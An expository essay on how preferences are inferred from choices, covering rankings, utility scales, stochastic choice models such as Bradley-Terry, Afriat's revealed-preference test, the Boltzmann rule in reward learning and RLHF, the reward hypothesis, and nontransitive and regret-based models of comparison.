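# Which structures count as human preferences when inferring them from behaviour

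## Choices, preferences and the models that connect them

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists from choices in the laboratory, and AI developers from which of two chatbot answers people pick. None of them observes a preference directly, so they assume a form that preferences take and fit it to the choices they observe. That form might be a place in a ranking, a position on a scale where distances mean something, or a value that an option has only alongside certain other options. A person might also hold several rankings at once, or build an answer out of deeper values when asked.

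The same choices can fit different assumptions about the structure of preferences. A traveller choosing between pairs of holidays takes Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. A plain ranking fits these choices, and so does a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. The choices also fit a context-dependent value, which is one that depends on the other options on offer or on how the question is put. For example, Bangkok might gain appeal whenever it is the middle option of three, a situation that never arose in her choices between two.

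The models can differ on choices she has not yet faced. If she is offered all three holidays, the ranking and the scale both predict Cardiff, while the context-dependent value may predict Bangkok. If she is offered Bangkok for certain or a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, the ranking makes no prediction, but the scale predicts Bangkok, because its value of 0.75 is higher than the coin toss's average of 0.5. A scale that puts Bangkok at 0.25 fits her original choices just as well but predicts the coin toss.

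### Rankings and scales

Decision theory starts from the preference relation, which records, for pairs of options, which one a person ranks at least as high as the other. This relation is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. For a finite set of options, these two properties are necessary and sufficient for assigning numbers to the options so that a more preferred option always gets a higher number. These numbers are called an ordinal utility. Only their order matters, so 0, 0.75, 1 and 0, 0.25, 1 are the same ordinal utility for the traveller, and averaging them is meaningless.

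The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that economists once largely treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure it and that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive the distances between options on a utility scale, as well as their order, from choices between lotteries.

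The traveller's three cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which uses them to illustrate the method. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, and $p$ is adjusted until she is indifferent. If this happens at $p = 3/4$, and Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$, and so is Bangkok. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be worth 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on either scale the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff. A utility is called cardinal when the relative sizes of the differences carry information, as well as the order. These numbers do not allow comparisons between people, because two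 travellers can both be indifferent at 3/4 even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least of the three.

The calculation takes for granted that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preference relation over lotteries:

1. Completeness: she can rank any two lotteries, or holds them tied.
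2. Transitivity: her ranking of lotteries has no cycles.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so after somebody mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.

The theorem states that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose average, called expected utility, ranks lotteries as she does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematics is therefore secure, and the dispute is over whether people's preferences meet the conditions.

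Some people object to continuity because it implies that a person would accept some tiny chance of death for ten dollars, but people who say they never would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence faces a stronger objection. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, a person first chooses between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain 2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of 2,500. If $u$ is utility and $u(0)=0$, the first choice requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$ and the second requires the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the three sums yields both choices, yet many people who make them do not seem irrational.

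### Choices that vary

The discussion so far has treated each choice as a fixed fact about the person, but people often change their answer when asked the same question twice. In the experiment behind *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants faced one earlier choice again, between options they were nearly indifferent between, and repeated their answer 70.8% of the time. Forgetting explains little of this. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked some questions several times in a row and told participants that the question would repeat, and 71% of participants still gave different answers. Almost all of the switching came in questions where neither option was clearly better.

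Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, give three explanations for why people answer the same question differently when it is repeated. People's tastes may fluctuate, so that each choice reveals their preference at that moment. Their tastes may be stable, but they sometimes make mistakes. Or they may want to randomise, perhaps because they are unsure. In an earlier experiment, 29% of participants paid to let a coin decide. Agranov and Ortoleva think all three happen, but the rarer answer is a mistake only under the second explanation.

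A model of variable choice works with choice probabilities. A choice probability is the share of repeated choices between two options in which the person takes a given one. The usual way to explain these shares is a random utility model, in which the person takes the option with the highest utility after the model adds random variation to each:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Pr[\,u(x) + \varepsilon_x \ge u(y) + \varepsilon_y\,]$$

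The term $\varepsilon$ can stand for a passing mood or for an error of judgment, and the formula looks the same either way. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent draws from one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution with unit scale, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores $s$:

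$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}$$

With a gap of 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate gaps from observed shares. This provides a second way to measure the distance between options, without lotteries. Two options are far apart if the person almost always chooses the same one. These distances need not agree with the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would find for the same person.

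Transitivity needs restating once choices vary. Suppose the traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam 73% of the time. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time, so she must choose Cardiff over Amsterdam at least 50% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the same conditions imply that A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of the other two, which here means at least 73%. Bradley-Terry is stricter still, because the two gaps of 1 must add up to a gap of 2, which gives a rate of 88%. Any data that fit Bradley-Terry therefore satisfy the strong condition, and any data that satisfy the strong condition also satisfy the weak one. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) explains this nesting in full.

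Each condition corresponds to a different account of how people compare options. When data cover every pair, strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly when choice probabilities depend only on where the two options lie on a single utility scale. The weak condition keeps the scale but allows some pairs to be harder to compare than others, regardless of the utility gap between them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of an experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These rates satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two rates would have predicted 88% for the third.

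These rates pool many people, so they could arise even if no one found chocolate and fruit hard to compare. Si shows that a group in which everyone has a fixed ranking can produce them: 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% rank fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat, fruit, M&M's. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity in pooled data is therefore weak evidence about any one person.

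Bradley-Terry, in its standard extension to larger menus, also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding or removing a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. The extension gives each option a share in proportion to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, the traveller would choose them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time from a menu of all three. The odds of Cardiff against Bangkok are about 2.7 to 1, the same as when they are the only two options. The assumption fails if Bangkok gains from being the middle option.

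### Learning a reward function from people

AI developers now use these models in reward learning, which fits a reward function to human choices, ratings or demonstrations. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and an artificial agent learns to accumulate those numbers. Developers use reward learning because a good reward function is hard to write by hand for most things people care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the main methods back to rational choice theory and argues that they have inherited its assumptions.

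Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from demonstrations. Given a record of how a person drives, for example, a program searches for a reward function under which that driving would be close to the best available. The method assumes that what the driver wants can be represented by a single number for each moment, summed over the trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that rewards of this form cannot express some preferences about how events unfold over time. The method also needs a planner, which is a model of how a person's preferences, biases and limits produce their behaviour. The common choice is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. For two options and $\beta = 1$ the rule is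 Bradley-Terry again. The planner has to come from outside the data, because the same driving fits many pairings of a planner with a reward function.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two answers to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score $r$. Training raises the sum of $\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so this is the Bradley-Terry model with a neural network supplying the scores. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The formula assumes that each answer has one score, regardless of which answer it is compared with, and that the gap between two scores determines how often annotators pick one over the other. Developers typically pool comparisons from many annotators, so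 the problem with the snack data applies here too.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods, Lambert says that annotators often mark how much better an answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but almost everyone reduces the mark to "chosen" or "rejected" before training. This discards the annotator's own report of strength, and the logistic formula instead infers distances from the pattern of wins and losses.

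Lambert argues that the field relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for annotators, whose preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular when the material is complex. Lambert lists these failures but does not measure them. Whether or not Lambert is right, the theorem does not apply to annotators' scores, because annotators compare finished answers and never lotteries. Yet the last stage of training maximises the average score over answers the model samples at random, which treats the scores as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

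### Two meanings of revealed preference

Economists have a name for reading preferences off choices, "revealed preference", and they have used it for two different ideas.

On one view, choice defines preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting again from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Older theory had derived choices from preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead begins with choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal summary of them. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set that also contains Y. Her preferences are then automatically complete, provided that she has to choose something.

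On the other view, choice is evidence of a separate state of mind. Most philosophers and decision theorists hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason is that choices also depend on beliefs, so what we can infer about a student's wants from her choice of degree depends on where she thinks the degree will lead. Another is that people have preferences over things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. On this view, completeness is no longer guaranteed, because a person may have no settled judgment on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

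The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the first idea in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). His objection, which *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* restates, is that the theory still relies on mental states, because saying that a choice reveals a preference presupposes an inner state for it to reveal. Whether a given choice expresses that state is then an empirical question. People choose strategically, and sometimes they choose so as to hide what they want.

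A defender can drop the word "reveal" and keep the definition, but Sen later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. By the simple definition, taking the apple is at least as good for her as taking nothing, and taking nothing is at least as good as taking the apple, so she is indifferent between them. In fact, she wants the apple but does not want to take the last piece of fruit.

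Some philosophers still defend the behavioural reading for economics because economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unspecified. That seems right for predicting what Erna will do at the next dinner with the same fruit. But a host who wants to please her needs to know why she left the apple to see that the remedy is to put out more fruit.

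## The view that one utility scale with noise is enough

The simplest model of choice assumes that a person has one fixed utility scale and that every departure from it is random error. Its defenders don't have to believe that anyone consults such a scale, only that the model describes choices well with very few numbers. For example, 100 holidays form 4,950 pairs, and a learner that assumed no structure would have to estimate a separate choice probability for each pair. A Bradley-Terry model needs only 99 scores, because one holiday's score can be set to zero.

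The scale also extends to options that nobody has tried. If scores depend on features such as price and weather, a learner that has fitted the scale to a few hundred choices can score a resort that opened last week. Reward models rely on this, because they mostly score answers that no annotator has seen. A machine can also maximise a single score directly, but if it has two rankings that disagree, somebody must first decide how to weigh them against each other.

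Another argument is that people have reason to keep their preferences in one ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, so she ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred stamp, whatever she has already paid, but a collector who notices that she is back where she started may well refuse to trade again. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that cyclic preferences are costly, and whether real people's choices contain such cycles is an empirical question.

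### Afriat's theorem

Any set of purchases fits a utility function that gives every bundle of goods the same value, since whatever the shopper buys is then as good as anything else. A useful test must therefore assume that she prefers more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the standard test, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

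Suppose an economist records the prices $p^t$ and the bundle $x^t$ that a shopper buys on each of $T$ occasions. Her purchase $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$ if $x^s$ would have cost no more at prices $p^t$, so that $p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$. It is strictly revealed preferred if $x^s$ would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, then $x^s$ is not strictly revealed preferred to $x^t$.

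Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. (Concave means that the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values.) One direction is easy, because a forbidden cycle would require a bundle to have higher utility than itself. For the other direction, the axiom guarantees that there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ with

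$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s, t,$$

and these yield a utility function directly:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\right].$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x^s) = u^s$. Any bundle $x$ she could have afforded on occasion $s$ has $p^s \cdot (x - x^s) \le 0$, so its utility is at most $u^s$. Her purchase was therefore optimal. Linear programming can find the numbers or show that none exist.

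This result strongly supports the one-scale view, because a shopper whose purchases contain no forbidden cycle behaves exactly as if she were maximising a well-behaved utility function. No other property of her behaviour needs checking. However, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, many different utility functions can fit the same purchases. Passing the test is evidence that she has a stable ranking of bundles, but it does not show how strongly she prefers one bundle to another.

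A violation needs only two budgets. Suppose a shopper spends 30 euros a week on coffee and tea:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Her purchase | Its cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 coffees, 6 teas | 30 | 27 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 coffees, 11 teas | 30 | 24 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second bundle and kept 3 euros, so the first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second. In week 2 she could have bought the first bundle and kept 6 euros, so the second is also strictly revealed preferred to the first, and no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

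Economists can measure how serious this violation is by how much money she wasted. If she likes the first bundle at least as much as the second, she wasted 6 euros in week 2. If she likes the second at least as much, she wasted 3 euros in week 1. Either way, she wasted at least 10% of her budget in one of the weeks. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index expresses this as a score of 0.9. To calculate it, an economist counts a purchase as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle cost at most a fraction $e$ of what she spent. Lowering $e$ from 1 discards comparisons, starting with those closest in cost, and the index is the level below which no violation remains. Here, the week 1 comparison is discarded once $e$ falls below 27/30, which removes the cycle.

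*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* generalises this reading. If a person scores 0.9, then whatever well-behaved utility function they have, they could have done as well in at least one round with a budget almost 10% smaller. The index can be 1 even when the axiom fails. This would happen if the week 2 bundle had cost exactly 30 euros in week 1, because the slightest reduction in $e$ would break the cycle. One large mistake can also lower the score more than many small ones.

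### How close people come

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran this test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a budget line on a graph and chose how to divide points between a blue and a red account. A computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line, which is the price of blue points in terms of red ones, changed from round to round.

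The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's violations. Only 22.8% of participants had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for calling someone a utility maximiser. On average, though, a person's largest fully consistent set of choices contained about 22 of the 25. An earlier laboratory study at Berkeley, with 93 students and staff and 50 budgets each, found a higher average index of 0.954.

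A sceptic can reply that a person who picks at random may also pass, which is a serious worry when there are few budgets. In the coffee and tea example, the two budget lines cross at 10 coffees and 10 teas. A shopper violates the axiom only if she buys more than 10 of the 15 coffees she can afford in week 1 and more than 10 of the 15 teas she can afford in week 2. If she picks a random point on each line, she does each of these a third of the time, so she fails the test one time in nine. If only her income had changed between the weeks, the lines would not have crossed and she could not have failed.

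The power of the test is the share of random choosers who fail it, which economists estimate by simulation. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random on budget lines like those in the experiment. All of them violated the axiom, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Luck therefore cannot explain the typical result, although a tenth of the real participants scored 0.676 or less, which is little better than the random average.

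A person can score better than a random chooser and still choose badly. Somebody who puts every point in the blue account in every round gets a perfect score, because her choices maximise the number of blue points. But when blue points cost more than red ones, she could have put everything in red and had the same chance of a larger prize. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's data, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, so some of the consistency in the original scores comes from choices that no sensible attitude to risk would explain.

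In experiments with unknown probabilities, too, people's choices fit some ranking better than they fit the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern described. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed 154 people who divided budgets among three assets, two of which paid out with unknown probabilities. Only 13% made choices that fitted some ranking exactly, but at least 68% scored above 0.9 for consistency. When the choices also had to maximise expected utility, nobody passed exactly and the share above 0.9 fell to 28.6%. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito tested students in a laboratory and a large sample of the US population, and also found that most people's choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility. The evidence is much stronger for a stable ordering than for a scale that a machine may average over lotteries.

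Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Testing consumer theory* (Adena, Huck and Rasul, 2025) reports a field experiment on charitable giving in which a standard utility model could explain the behaviour of at least 80% of people. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two consistency scores for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, one based on 22 budget choices similar to the Dutch ones and the other on two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among another 302 customers, scores on three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing money and food, were moderately correlated.

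This seems at odds with another of Choi and colleagues' findings, that a one standard deviation rise in the index was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, which they took as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. Perhaps saving and investing resemble the budget task more than buying vegetables does. The supermarket result suggests that a person's noise varies between settings even if her utility scale is stable, so a learner's estimate of how erratically she chooses in one setting may be useless in another.

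### Why the noise should take the Boltzmann form

To recover a scale from noisy choices, a learner needs to know how likely each error is. Besides the random choosers, Choi and colleagues simulated people who maximised a fixed utility function with error, choosing each allocation with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma U}$. This is the Boltzmann rule of reward learning, with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for the rule, which rest on quite different assumptions.

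One comes from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. It requires that picking an option from a large menu be exactly as likely as first narrowing the menu to a smaller one that contains the option and then picking it from there. With the traveller's scores of 2, 1 and 0, she narrows the menu to Cardiff and Bangkok 91% of the time and then picks Cardiff 73% of the time, which gives the 66.5% that she picks Cardiff from all three. If every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom implies that each has a positive weight $v$ and that

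$$P(x \text{ from } S) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}.$$

Writing $v(x)$ as $e^{\beta U(x)}$ gives the Boltzmann rule, but this only changes the notation. The axiom also gives odd results for near-duplicates. If she is offered a second Cardiff holiday that differs only in the hotel's wallpaper, the odds that she goes to Cardiff rather than Bangkok double, from about 2.7 to 5.4.

The maximum entropy argument concerns the observer rather than the chooser. Suppose an observer knows only the average utility of someone's choices. Many probability distributions over the options have that average, and the observer wants the one that adds no further information. Entropy, $-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$, measures how spread out a distribution is, and the distribution that maximises it for a given average is $P(x) \propto e^{\beta U(x)}$, where the average fixes $\beta$. In inverse reinforcement learning,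 the constraints come from features of the demonstrated behaviour, such as how often a driver changes lane. The argument holds as long as the observer knows nothing else. Once psychologists have shown that people overweight small probabilities, for example, an observer who leaves that out is ignoring available information.

A third justification treats errors as the result of saving effort. The person starts with default probabilities $P_0$, and moving away from them takes thought, which has a cost. She picks the probabilities $P$ that maximise

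$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

The second sum measures how far she has moved from the default, and $1/\beta$ is the weight on that distance. The solution is $P(x) \propto P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$. This becomes the Boltzmann rule only if her default is to pick every option equally often. If she has habits, the learner infers a utility of $U(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log P_0(x)$ and mistakes part of the habit for liking. Unlike maximum entropy, this is a claim about how people think, and it could be false. The effort of making a decision might depend on how complicated the options are rather than on how far the final probabilities lie from the default.

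These routes lead to the same formula, but none of them is evidence that people choose this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that human errors are systematic: people respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge high and low probabilities. Adjusting a single $\beta$ can make all of a person's errors more or less frequent without biasing them in any direction, so it cannot represent these patterns.

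### Whether one number can express any goal

The reward hypothesis, named by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the claim in reinforcement learning that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If it is right, a learner can represent any human goal as a reward function.

The reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just for an agent to behave in a specified way. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a designer can then give the agent +1 for the specified action in each state and −1 for any other. On a more demanding reading, a goal is a preference relation over everything that might happen. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions such a relation must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. It considers preferences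 over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over whole histories exists, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

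When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the axiom has a simple reading. Suppose a coin decides whether the traveller gets Cardiff after a night in an airport hotel or Amsterdam without one. She must be indifferent between this and a coin toss between Amsterdam after the hotel night and Cardiff without one. Each lottery has the same chance of the hotel and the same chance of each city, and she must not care which city the hotel night comes before. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

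$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Ordinary goals can violate the fifth axiom. Someone may like fish and pasta equally but not want the same dinner two nights in a row. She is indifferent between the two dinners taken alone, but prefers pasta the night after eating fish. No value of $\gamma$ can turn a difference of zero into a preference. A designer can fix this by including last night's dinner in today's state, so the example is more an objection to a particular choice of state than to reward itself.

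Goals with hard limits are harder for this view to accommodate. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service that keeps its expected accident rate under a limit. It prefers a slow route within the limit to a fast route that exceeds it. Suppose it must then choose between two mixtures, each giving an even chance of one of these routes or a third, very safe one. If both mixtures fall within the limit, the firm prefers the one with the fast route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives fall outside the goals their theorem covers. A critic could equally conclude that independence is too strong, since it makes sense to want a limit on accidents.

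They also reply to the objection that people are irrational. They argue that goals are distinct from the behaviour people produce in pursuing them, so erratic behaviour does not show that the goals break the axioms. This argument helps a designer who starts from a goal and wants to write a reward function for it, but it is much less help to a learner who starts from the behaviour and has to work out which irregularities belong to the goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* concludes that a reward function fitted by inverse reinforcement learning may describe a person's preferences poorly unless those preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the usual four.

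Later writers have mostly accepted the theorem and argued about its conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals" and "purposes" mean. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure, and recommends that designers stay open to other ways of describing what an agent should do. The obstacle is the completeness axiom. If a person can neither rank two outcomes nor call them tied, a reward function cannot express this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

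## The view that value belongs to comparisons, not to single options

In the models so far, each option has its own value, and a person compares two options by seeing which value is higher. Some economists and psychologists think people instead judge options directly against each other, and that these judgments may not fit any set of values for the individual options. Similarly, one football team can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first, so no ranking of the teams matches all three results.

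Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, gave preferences of this kind a mathematical form. He replaced the utility function $u(x)$ with a function $v(x, y)$ of two options. It is positive if the person prefers $x$, negative if she prefers $y$ and zero if she is indifferent. The only general requirement is that

$$v(x, y) = -v(y, x),$$

so that it makes no difference which option comes first.

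A utility function is the special case $v(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$. Comparisons then add up, meaning that $v(x,y) + v(y,z) = v(x,z)$ for any three options. Conversely, if comparisons always add up, any option $o$ can serve as a reference point, and setting $u(x) = v(x,o)$ gives $v(x,y) = v(x,o) + v(o,y) = u(x) - u(y)$. A ranking requires only the weaker condition that whenever $v(x,y)$ and $v(y,z)$ are both at least zero, $v(x,z)$ is too. Shafer's function doesn't have to meet even this condition, so it allows cycles. It keeps completeness, since every pair gets a number.

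The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that giving up transitivity makes "prefer" meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared "prefer" to "longer than", since it would be unclear what a number for length measured if length were not transitive. Shafer's result weakens the analogy. He showed that economists can still solve a maximisation problem to work out what a shopper with nontransitive preferences buys within her budget. The numbers he used measure something about pairs of options, as a football score does about two teams, and they are useful even though they don't measure anything about single options.

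An unrestricted $v$ needs a separate value for every pair of options, and knowing the values for some pairs doesn't help predict the rest. The theories that psychologists and economists use therefore build $v$ out of simpler parts.

### Comparing one feature at a time

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the additive difference model, in which a person compares two options feature by feature and then adds up the results:

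$$v(x,y) = \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big).$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ determines how much a difference on that feature counts. If each $\phi_i$ only multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum reduces to a difference between two utilities. If small differences count for disproportionately little on some feature, preferences can form cycles.

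Suppose the traveller is choosing between hotel rooms that cost 100, 110 and 120 euros, each a little better than the last. She ignores price gaps of 10 euros, but when the gap is larger she takes the cheaper room. Let each step up in quality count for 1, a price gap of 10 euros for 0 and a price gap of 20 euros for 4.

| Comparison | Quality | Price | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 room against 100 room | +1 | 0 | +1 |
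| 120 room against 110 room | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 120 room against 100 room | +2 | −4 | −2 |

She accepts each step up but prefers the cheapest room to the most expensive. If her choices vary at random, we can put $v$ into the logistic formula in place of the difference between two scores. She then accepts each step up 73% of the time, but takes the 120 room over the 100 room only 12% of the time, where Bradley-Terry would predict 88%. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) found that the most frequent cycles in two experiments on lotteries were of this kind, in which people accept a chain of small trades and then undo them with a large one.

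A threshold does not produce cycles if it applies to each option as a whole. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but a single scale $u$ can still describe her if she prefers one cup to another only when their utilities differ by more than some amount $\delta$. If she prefers A to B and B to C, the gap between A and C is more than $2\delta$, so she also prefers A to C. Her strict preferences therefore never form a cycle. The traveller's preferences form a cycle because her threshold applies only to price.

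Thresholds can also produce a cycle when no two features always conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box beats the second because its red ball is more attractive, the second beats the third on green, and the third beats the first on blue. In each comparison the other two colours are tied.

### Regret

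Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, applies the same idea to gambles. Its features are the possible states of the world. A person who picks gamble $f$ over gamble $g$ compares, in each state $s$, what she gets with what she would have got:

$$v(f,g) = \sum_s p(s)\,\psi\big(f(s), g(s)\big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the state and $\psi$ measures how good it is to have the first prize while missing out on the second. As with $v$, swapping the prizes reverses the sign of $\psi$. If $\psi(a,b) = u(a) - u(b)$, the formula becomes the difference between two expected utilities. Regret theory departs from this by letting large gaps count for more than their share, because missing out on 20 euros may hurt more than twice as much as missing out on 10.

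Suppose a die decides the payoffs, in euros, of three gambles:

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| G | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| H | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a gap of 10 counts for 1 and a gap of 20 for 3. F does worse than G by 10 in the first two columns and better by 20 in the third, so $v(F,G) = \tfrac13(-1 - 1 + 3) = \tfrac13$, and she prefers F. By the same calculation she prefers G to H and H to F. Each gamble offers an equal chance of 0, 10 and 20 euros, so expected utility theory treats them as the same lottery and predicts that she is indifferent. Regret theory predicts that she has these preferences because she cares which prizes occur together.

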